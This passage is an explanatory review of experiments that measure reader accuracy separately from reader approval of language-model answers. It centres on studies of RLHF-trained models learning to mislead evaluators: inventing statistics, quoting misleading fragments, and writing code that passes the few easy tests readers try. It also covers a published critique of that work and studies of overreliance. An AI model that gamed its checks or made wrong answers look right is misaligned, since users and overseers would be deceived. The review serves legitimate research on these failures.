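# Experimental designs for measuring reader accuracy separately from reader approval

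## Reader approval, reader accuracy and the gap between them

Reader approval is a favourable judgement of a text, whether a high rating, a preference for it over another text, or acceptance of it as correct. Reader accuracy is the share of a reader's verdicts, answers or beliefs that match the ground truth, an answer key that the experimenter holds and the reader does not see. The two can diverge when people read the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, someone may find a model's explanation of a tax rule clear and trust it, but still be wrong afterwards about what the rule requires. An approval-accuracy gap exists when approval is higher, or rises more, than the texts' correctness or the readers' accuracy warrants.

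Reader accuracy can be distinguished from reader approval only where a right answer exists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Readers can judge the poems only by taste. The question of who is president of the United States has a right answer, and experiments on the gap use questions of that kind, such as what happened in a story, whether a program works, or what a sum comes to.

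### Why one rating cannot show both

Raters often score answers from 1 to 5. In Lambert's version, a 5 goes to an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 to an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful. Anyone who later finds a 1 in the data cannot tell whether the rater caught a mistake or just found the answer useless. Nor can they tell from a 5 whether the answer was correct, because the rater had no answer key and could only judge whether it seemed correct.

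Rating correctness on a separate scale would distinguish it from clarity, but the rating would still be the rater's opinion. To learn whether the rater was right, the experimenter has to check that opinion against independent evidence. Choices between two answers have the same limit. Lambert points out that the answer people choose is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

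Questions about trust don't measure reader accuracy either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and argue that neither a high trust rating nor frequent agreement with the program shows that people relied on it when they should have. Someone who accepts all the advice of a program that is usually right will score well without judging any of it.

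This matters outside the laboratory because developers train models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and asks people to judge its outputs, usually by choosing between two. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, and adjusts the language model until its outputs get high predicted scores.

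That procedure does not include checking answers against a key unless the developer adds one. Developers often do this for mathematics and code. Lambert describes a newer method that rewards answers that pass an automatic check, and RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Ratings presumably keep most of their influence where no such check exists. In those cases, writing in a way that makes wrong answers look right can earn the same reward as being right.

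Ratings also decide how models rank. On Arena, a public website once called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Developers test unreleased models there under code names. In an earlier post, the site's operators, then trading as LMArena, told visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. They accurately described the leaderboard as showing which models people prefer.

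Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, object to companies treating reader votes as evidence that a model has improved. They note that many votes come from anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on an answer. LMArena has a higher opinion of its voters because they are unpaid and so vote out of interest, some of them on subjects they know well. But even interested voters have no answer key to check the answers against.

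### Four things an experiment can measure

Experimenters can record four quite different things, and the word "approval" commonly covers two of them.

The simplest measure of reader approval is a quality rating or a preference. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) show people two step-by-step plans for answering the same question and ask them to pick the one they expect to help more, or declare a tie. This judgement is about the text, and it may rest on length or tone as easily as on substance. The experimenter needs no answer key to collect it.

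Judging whether a text is correct demands more of the reader than rating it. Wen and colleagues show people a question and a model's answer and ask them whether the answer is right. They call the share of outputs that people consider correct "human approval", and other studies often use "approval" in the same way. The term can easily mislead newcomers, because approval in this sense is already a judgement of accuracy. A reader may give a wrong answer four stars for its clear prose without making a mistake, but accepting it as correct is an error, so a rise in acceptance of wrong answers is a rise in reader error.

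A reader's beliefs about a subject can also differ from their judgment of a text about it. They may distrust a response and still absorb its main claim, or accept a correct response after misreading it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses belief elicitation to measure the reader's beliefs. Participants rate the accuracy of a statement on a five-point scale, read a model's response to it, and rate the statement again, but they never grade the response.

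In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants estimate the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question was right, and then choose an answer of their own. A reader can doubt the model's answer and still have reason to choose it. If they give the model's option a 40% chance and each of the other three 20%, they should pick the model's option because it is still the most likely.

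A reader who holds a correct belief after reading may have held it beforehand. Raees and Papangelis likewise object that the accuracy of final decisions does not distinguish people who weighed the advice from people who already agreed with it. Most of the experiments they review therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it.

The remaining measure is performance on a task done with the text. In Balepur and colleagues' study, participants choose between two plans, then work through the question with one of them, assigned at random. The experimenters record whether the first answer is right and how many seconds it took. They instructed the models not to reveal the answer in a plan, so readers have to reach their own answer rather than accept or reject one. The result therefore also depends on the reader's skill, since someone who carries out a step badly can get the wrong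 answer even with a sound plan.

Because there are so many measures, the same words can refer to different comparisons. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) take their accuracy figure from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that measures whether a chatbot keeps its correct answers under pressure from a simulated user. Their approval figures are ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust that people gave after discussing contested policies with the chatbot. Nobody scored those people's beliefs against an answer key. Naveed and Fain say that the accuracy figure and the ratings come from different tasks, so the comparison cannot directly show whether people would prefer the less accurate answer.

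### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its output correctness is 60%, regardless of what readers think of the answers. Readers then accept or reject each answer. They accept 50 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, so approval, measured as acceptance, is 74%. Reader accuracy is the share of answers that readers judge correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Here they accept 50 right answers and reject 16 wrong ones, so reader accuracy is 66%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that readers accept, which is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

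Then somebody rewrites the explanations to be more persuasive without changing the answers. A new group of similar readers accepts 54 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

| | Original answers | Persuasive rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 50 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 24 | 32 |
| Output correctness | 60% | 60% |
| Approval (acceptance) | 74% | 86% |
| Reader accuracy | 66% | 62% |
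| False positive rate | 60% | 80% |

The rewritten answers are no better or worse than the originals, but readers judge them less accurately, catching 8 mistakes where the earlier group caught 16. Their accuracy is 62%, barely above the 60% a person would score by accepting every answer unread. A developer who saw only the approval figures would wrongly conclude that the rewrite had improved the answers.

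Reader accuracy falls by only four points because readers also approve four more right answers after the rewrite, which offsets half of the loss from approving more wrong ones. The false positive rate, which is measured only on wrong answers, rises by twenty points. But it doesn't count right answers that readers reject, so a reader who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero and an accuracy of 40%. Research on AI advice has a closely related term, over-reliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses for agreeing with an AI system when it is wrong.

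How large the gap is depends on what the experimenter subtracts. Approval exceeds output correctness by 14 points before the rewrite and 26 after it. It exceeds reader accuracy by 8 points and then by 24. The comparison with output correctness has a simple make-up:

approval − output correctness = (wrong answers accepted − right answers rejected) ÷ all answers

The gap is (24 − 10) ÷ 100 for the original answers and (32 − 6) ÷ 100 for the rewrite. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones offset each other in this formula, but both lower reader accuracy. If 60 of 100 answers were right, and readers accepted 40 of those and 20 wrong ones, they would approve of 60% and the gap would be zero, although they had misjudged 40 answers. The same readers would produce a larger gap on a set with fewer right answers.

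Yes-or-no verdicts also hide how sure readers are, so some experimenters ask for the probability that an answer is right. These probabilities can be used to measure both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a reader's stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a reader is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers they mark at 80% will be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the reader's overall level of trust.

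Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show how far the two can diverge. They imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.6. Their example is about the model's own confidence, but it also applies to readers. A reader who writes 60% beside each of the 100 answers above is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong.

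Steyvers and colleagues measure both calibration and discrimination in people. For calibration, they sort the judgements into bins by confidence, find the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more judgements. The result is the expected calibration error, which is ideally zero. For discrimination, they use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

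Let the readers in the example write 90% beside every answer they accept and 10% beside every answer they reject. Of the 74 original answers they accept, about 68% are right, and of the 26 they reject, about 38% are. The calibration error is then

0.74 × |0.90 − 0.68| + 0.26 × |0.10 − 0.38| ≈ 0.24

and it grows to 0.28 after the rewrite. The AUC, counting ties as half, drops from 0.62 to 0.55, not far from guessing. The calibration error does not record direction, and here it adds together too much faith in the accepted answers and too much doubt about the rejected ones. Both figures also assume that people report what they really think, which is why some experimenters pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest probability earns the most on average.

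### Three views of the gap

Researchers disagree about what a gap like the one in the example shows. Wen and colleagues hold that the text misleads readers, because training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers harder to recognize. On the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, readers accept wrong answers when checking would take more effort than they expect it to be worth. Balepur and colleagues argue that a text's helpfulness depends on what people manage to do with it, so their preferences are the wrong thing to measure.

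These views lead to different choices in experimental design. If readers are saving effort, then more time, higher pay for accuracy or an easier way to check should shrink the gap. If the text misleads people who are already trying hard, those changes should help less, and it becomes important whether readers can see the evidence and know the subject well enough to use it. Anyone who cares only about performance will look first at what readers are asked to do, because a preference, a verdict and a finished task can lead to different conclusions about the same text. Every measure of accuracy also depends on the source of the answer key and, when readers state probabilities, on how the experimenter scores them.

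## The view that a gap shows misleading text

Wen and colleagues treat a gap as a property of the text and of the training that shaped it. The case for this view rests on a controlled comparison in which the same people judge answers from two models, with the same questions, time limit and reference material. They do not know which model wrote which answer. Readers who are tired, hurried or ignorant bring those failings to both models, so the failings cannot explain why they accept one model's answers more often. If that model is right no more often than the other by the answer key, the extra acceptance must come from its text.

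When the two models are the same model before and after a stage of training, the training is the only difference between them. It must therefore have made the text more acceptable without making it more correct.

This argument explains only the increase. If readers accept 40% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it, the text explains the additional 25 points. The original 40 may come from haste, hard questions or a habit of trusting confident explanations. The argument also doesn't show how the text leads readers to accept wrong answers. Readers may accept a tangled program because it takes longer to check, in which case effort is also part of the explanation.

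### Why training might produce such text

Wen and colleagues had a reason to expect this from RLHF, which rewards predicted approval rather than correctness. If people tend to believe confident arguments, the reward model will probably learn to score such arguments highly, whether or not they are right.

Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, and it doesn't necessarily fool people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing model that did well on an automatic measure while producing summaries that people could barely read. A person would reject those at a glance. Misleading people is harder, because the tricks that raise the automatic score must also work on human readers who took no part in the training, and only a test on such readers can show whether they do.

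They named the effect they were looking for U-Sophistry, with the U standing for "unintended". They contrasted their work with earlier studies in which researchers had told a model to deceive, trained it on bad behaviour or given it rewards designed to be exploited. They wrote that their own training followed standard practice.

### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues released the work in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used two tasks with answer keys. The reading task came from QuALITY, a test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For each question, they kept the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The reading answer key came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. The programming task came from APPS, a collection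 of problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The models were small even then, with seven billion parameters: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Both first learned to imitate example answers, which gave the "before" version. Reinforcement learning then produced the "after" version, with a different reward in each of three set-ups:

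- For reading with a task-specific reward, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions.
- For reading with a general reward, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, where there were too few human verdicts to learn from, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule imitated readers, who in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with readers' verdicts. This was nearly as high as the correlation between one reader and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the full answer key and readers (0.49).

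Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues originally hired 45 people for the reading answers and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining readers were more careful as a group, so the results are harder to attribute to people who accept anything.

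Readers judged both versions' answers to 250 questions in each task. No reader saw the same question twice or knew which version had written an answer. Readers had three minutes for a reading question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50%, or "not sure", counted as a refusal.

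### What happened to approval and accuracy

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly improved.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

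In the reading task with the task-specific reward, the error rate (100% minus reader accuracy) reached 58.5%, so readers who had the passage in front of them did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

The smallest rise in approval came with the largest rise in error. Rejecting right answers lowers approval but raises error, so the two figures together show which kind of mistake grew. If correctness stayed exactly constant, then

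change in wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in error) ÷ 2

change in right answers rejected = (change in error − change in approval) ÷ 2

with everything measured as a share of all answers. For the task-specific reward, the formulas give 10.8 more points of wrong answers accepted and 4.8 more points of right answers rejected. For programming, they give about 14 and 0. The general reward comes out at 8.4 and −1.0. Two of the three set-ups therefore fit the description of wrong answers becoming more convincing. With the task-specific reward, readers also became worse at recognizing right answers, which a more persuasive text would not obviously cause.

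Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate using only questions that both versions got wrong. Otherwise the trained version might have looked more misleading merely because its mistakes fell on harder questions. The reading task had only two options, so both versions had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments for it. This isolates the effect of the text unusually well. The comparison is less controlled in the programming task, because two wrong programs can be wrong in quite different ways. The rate also excludes every mistake that only one version made.

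They then checked other explanations for the increase. Error rates rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% of programmers (nine people), so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. The average increase was statistically significant in each set-up, though only just in programming (p = 0.049). The programmers didn't try less hard with the trained version either. They spent 558 seconds on each of its programs, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests. Time spent revealed little about the readers' effort, because they used the full three minutes with both versions.

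Wen and colleagues also trained versions with the answer key itself as the reward and showed readers 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. In the reading task, however, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation. Readers found the explanations unconvincing and often chose "not sure", which counted as refusal. They may therefore have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the explanations were poor for right and wrong answers alike.

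### How the texts changed

The readers' written reasons partly show what had changed. Both reading versions invented evidence, but the earlier version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained version argued consistently for one option. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and a reader accepted it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Elsewhere it quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which readers can't detect by looking up the quotation.

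The trained programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that readers looked for first, such as indexing past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier version passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test its reader tried. The trained version passed 26.8% of the full set but passed every test its reader wrote.

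Training rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and the readers similarly relied on a few easy tests. The programming result shows that a model can learn to satisfy a shallow check and that people who check in the same way will miss its errors. It does not show whether a reward learned from human preferences would have the same effect on programs, because the experiment did not use one.

### The challenge to the training

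Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) that the experiment did not use ordinary training. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. They object to using this experiment as evidence of how often it happens when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

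They had meant to build on the work and began by rerunning the code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose while correctness fell somewhat. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, to about 98% of questions. Even the "before" version that Wen and colleagues released answered B 88.5% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to missing text. During training, the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. They gave GPT-4o the cut and uncut stories, and it judged that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text lacked the information needed to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, with none of the story. It could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text, so the language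 model could seldom learn to be right, though it could always learn to sound plausible.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these features, which is nearly true. An appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, although the code gave that model part of it, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated.

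They then ran a corrected version in which the language model and the reward model both received the whole story. Because Llama 2 cannot process such long texts, they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

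Because several things had changed at once, they repeated the run with the new model and instructions but without the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounts for much of the improvement. Yet correctness no longer fell as it had in the original. This undercuts their statement that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, since a different model and different instructions were enough to stop the fall. It also makes their definition of reward hacking important, because they count a run as hacked only when the reward rises and correctness falls. A run with rising reward and flat correctness would not count, even though Wen and colleagues drew their conclusion from rising approval and nearly flat correctness.

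Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, so a run without reward hacking should not mislead readers either. This argument is persuasive about whether approval would outpace correctness, but it applies less to the false positive rate, which covers only wrong answers. The corrected model still gets 28 of every 100 questions wrong, and nobody has tested how many of those mistakes readers would catch.

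Suppose these wrong answers were as convincing as the originals, with readers accepting 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. Readers would then accept about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions before training (51 × 0.467) and about 20 after it (28 × 0.702). They would be worse at spotting each mistake but would accept fewer mistakes overall. A corrected run can therefore remove most of the practical harm in this task without settling the claim about misleading text.

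The criticism applies less strongly to the programming task. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues, who ran only small checks on this task, said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The main weaknesses of the programming result are that it relies on ten readers and a hand-made reward.

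### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, together with a reply from Wen and colleagues. In the reply, Wen and colleagues call their experiment a model organism, meaning a model built with a known flaw so that researchers can study it. They say the design included the flaws in the reward but not the deception of human readers. They had not told the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples, or rewarded deception as such. They argue that using a reward that a model can exploit does not make the exploitation intentional, because otherwise most work with imperfect rewards would count as intentional too.

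They also defend the set-up as realistic. They say that cutting off long texts is common in widely used training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on full texts, although the leading laboratories can. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document, as earlier debate studies on the same reading test had done.

The point about intention is fair, and they concede that intention comes in degrees. But their answer changes what the experiment is evidence for. The original paper presented the effect as something that emerges from standard practice and distinguished it from studies with rewards designed to be hacked, so a reader would not have thought its reward was deliberately flawed. The argument about hurried judges also doesn't fit the task-specific reward well, because the people who provided its training data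 were told to do their best and had no time limit.

The critique makes it more striking that arguments shaped to score well with a reward model that had no access to the story also convinced human readers who could check them against it, at least within three minutes.

### What the comparison can establish

The dispute involves two separate claims. The first is that readers accepted more wrong answers from the trained versions. This claim rests on blind verdicts about the same questions, scored against an independent key, and the critique does not undermine it. The second is that ordinary preference training produces such versions. Adding readers or questions would not strengthen this claim. Its support depends on how many training runs an experimenter compares and how closely they resemble normal practice, and the main results come from only three set-ups.

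Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Position* about research on deception and other human-like failures in AI systems. Fluri co-wrote both this paper and the critique. They argue that a claim about what a model does and a claim about what causes it need different kinds of evidence, and that researchers too rarely test how far their results depend on their own design choices. When they scored one set of model outputs with different automatic judges and cut-off rules, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

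The 50% cut-off for approval is a similar choice. When a reader moves from "not sure" to 75% confidence in a wrong program, their verdict changes from correct to a false positive. In programming, most of the additional mistakes were at 75% confidence, not 100%. Reporting the results at more than one cut-off would show how much of the rise comes from firm belief and how much from small shifts across 50%.

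To make the claim about training, an experimenter would need to state exactly what the model and the reward model received, and repeat the training with other models and random starting points. The same readers could then evaluate trained versions with and without a suspected fault. The obvious next test in the reading task is to show people the corrected model's wrong answers beside those of its starting version.

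### Later comparisons with human readers

Several later studies compare models that differ in their training, but most measure only part of what is needed to assess this argument. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), teams of assessors compared a model with a version trained on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The assessments measure preference rather than reader accuracy. One team preferred the trained version in 35.3% of cases and the original in 6.7%, and judged that both had failed in 31.3%. Its preferences depended heavily on who had written the requests. It preferred the trained version for 64% of its own requests, but for only 18% and 24% of those from the other two teams.

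*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds a measure of the text itself. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase on the starting model. In a set of shopping conversations, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Approval and misleading language rose together, as the view predicts. But counting misleading phrases does not show what people believed after reading them.

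*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which measured changes in opinion among nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Those in the treatment groups talked about politics with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared two releases of GPT-4o that, according to them, differed only in the later stages of training. The newer one moved opinions 3.5 points further, and the share of its factual claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among a model's candidate replies. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

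The study measured political opinions, which have no answer key, so it did not measure reader accuracy. A model instructed to persuade is also a poor guide to ordinary preference training. The study still complicates the idea of misleading text, because it suggests that a text can become more convincing and less accurate without its errors being what convinces readers. The best predictor of persuasion was how many factual claims a model made. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. The false claims may therefore have been a by-product of packing in more information, not what changed people's minds.

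*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a full test because it measured both what people thought of a chatbot and how well they did by following it. Two hundred people shopped for products whose features they could not see. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask a chatbot that had the full list of features. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to keep the product.

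Half of the participants used a model trained on ratings given straight after a conversation. The rest used a model trained on ratings given after the evaluator had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. Both models had the same starting model and were otherwise trained the same way. The researchers scored each decision as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase earned the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

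| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, but those who used the model trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Similar people shopping under the same conditions made much better decisions with the other model, so the difference comes from what the chatbots wrote. This supports the view that the training signal can make a text misleading in a way that can't be detected from readers' approval.

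The study doesn't show what ordinary preference training does, for reasons similar to those raised in the dispute over the reading task. The training ratings came from another language model imitating a customer, not from people. Shoppers also had no way to check what the chatbot told them, so the results don't show whether misleading text was merely hard to detect or impossible to detect. Liang and colleagues found in simulations that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while making decisions worse. But no participants used the starting model, and the study would have needed a third group of shoppers who did to show whether the training had the same effect on people.

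## The view that a gap shows readers saving effort

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment could not check what the chatbot told them. Readers usually can check a text, but doing so takes time and concentration. If most of the answers are right, checking will usually lead readers to accept an answer they could have accepted at once, and a reader paid a flat fee earns nothing extra for catching the wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong answers in these conditions are making a strategic choice. They were responding to experiments in which people over-relied on AI advice even when it came with an explanation, which some researchers had attributed to cognitive bias or misplaced trust.

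On this view, the gap comes from the reading situation, so the same person reading the same text should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or a mistake would do more harm. People's own accounts fit this view. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check a chatbot. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported being more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge it unaided, and when it seemed illogical. But people may check less often than they say.

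### Checking against accepting

Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on behavioural economics to describe a person's choice between relying on the AI's answer and engaging with the task, either by doing it alone or by verifying the answer. Each strategy has benefits, such as money or the satisfaction of being right, and drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes. People choose the strategy that seems most worthwhile to them, though not necessarily by conscious calculation.

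Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for a similar choice, between accepting the AI's answer and solving the task alone. A person should accept when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right alone) − effort cost ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

So it can make sense for readers to accept an answer from an AI that is less accurate than they are, if the difference is too small to justify the effort of answering the question themselves.

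The same reasoning applies to checking a text. Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that a check exposes a wrong answer with probability d and never makes the reader reject a right one. A reader who accepts everything gives the correct verdict with probability p, and one who checks everything does so with probability p + (1 − p)d. If S is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong verdict, and c is the cost of a check, then checking pays when

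(1 − p) × d × S > c

For example, suppose 80% of the answers are right and a check exposes 75% of the wrong ones. Checking then raises reader accuracy from 80% to 95%, which is worth 0.15 cents per answer if each correct verdict earns a bonus of 1 cent, and 7.5 cents if it earns 50 cents. For a reader who values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than about half a second at the low bonus or 22 seconds at the high one.

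If a check takes 15 seconds, this reader should accept everything when paid 1 cent and check everything when paid 50 cents. With the same text, the higher payment would reduce the false positive rate from 100% to 25% and the gap between approval and output correctness from 20 points to 5.

The formula also shows why a reader can have a high false positive rate without having poor judgement. If the model were right 98% of the time, it would be worth spending only about two seconds on a check, even at the high bonus. The reader should then accept every answer, including the wrong ones, and would still be right 98% of the time.

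### The maze experiments

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes with four possible exits, so that they could vary the difficulty of the task separately from the difficulty of checking an answer. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

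The study had 731 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They practised with feedback on their answers, then worked without it so that their opinion of the AI would stay stable.

The first study (340 people) varied the size of the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, over-reliance was higher in 25×25 mazes than in 10×10 ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25×25 mazes. It reduced over-reliance in 50×50 mazes. This fits the idea that an explanation helps when it saves a lot of work, since people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a path through it.

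The second study compared the 170 people who had seen highlighted paths with 170 new participants, who got the same kind of path written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). The list takes much longer to follow. Over-reliance was higher with the list than with the highlighting in both medium and hard mazes, and the list did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. The extra effort of using the list therefore seems to have cancelled out its benefit.

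A third, exploratory study added 31 people to the earlier hard-maze groups. For 15 of them, the highlighted path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of these 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three.

The fourth study varied the reward for a correct answer. In hard mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they over-relied less for the higher bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the effects as statistical model estimates, not percentage points. The estimate was 0.93 for the bonus (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46) and 2.47 for the highlighted path (1.72 to 3.36). Highlighting the path, which made checking easier, apparently mattered more than raising the bonus.

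In the last study, 76 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer. The lower amount moved after each choice towards the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written moves. They clearly valued explanations that saved effort. But highlighting had not clearly reduced over-reliance in the medium mazes of the first study, so people may give up credits to save effort without catching more mistakes.

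Before the maze studies, the researchers registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the answer highlighted. They stopped both far short of the planned number of participants because no large effect was appearing, and did not report the results. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. At least 17 of 57 people in one group mentioned skimming, scanning or searching.

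That may well be right, but it leaves the account dependent on evidence from mazes, where a line through a wall is plainly wrong. A false sentence in an explanation is rarely that obvious.

### What should shrink the gap

If readers are saving effort, the terms of the formula indicate what effect each design choice should have. More time should help only if the time limit was stopping readers from making a check they thought worthwhile. A reader who wants to move on to other paid work will hurry with or without a limit.

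Paying readers more should help if the pay depends on their being right, since a larger flat fee does not change S. It should do little when readers cannot find the mistakes even if they look. The behaviour that earns the bonus also matters. In their own experiment, which used images, Holstein and colleagues paid extra for correct answers that people gave without accepting the AI's suggestion. Some people rejected good advice or copied it while claiming to work alone.

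Easier checking lowers c and often raises d as well, so it should have the most dependable effect.

The clearest evidence against this view would be a gap that persists when checking takes little effort, is effective and is well paid. An experimenter would need to establish the first two conditions separately, for instance by having another group check every answer and recording how long they take and how many errors they find. Otherwise, a persistent gap might only mean that checking was harder than it looked, and no result could count against the view. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in a similar way when they suggest that earlier attempts to reduce over-reliance failed because some tasks were too easy or some explanations too complicated. These hypotheses are reasonable, but they were proposed after the results were known.

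### Tests with language model text

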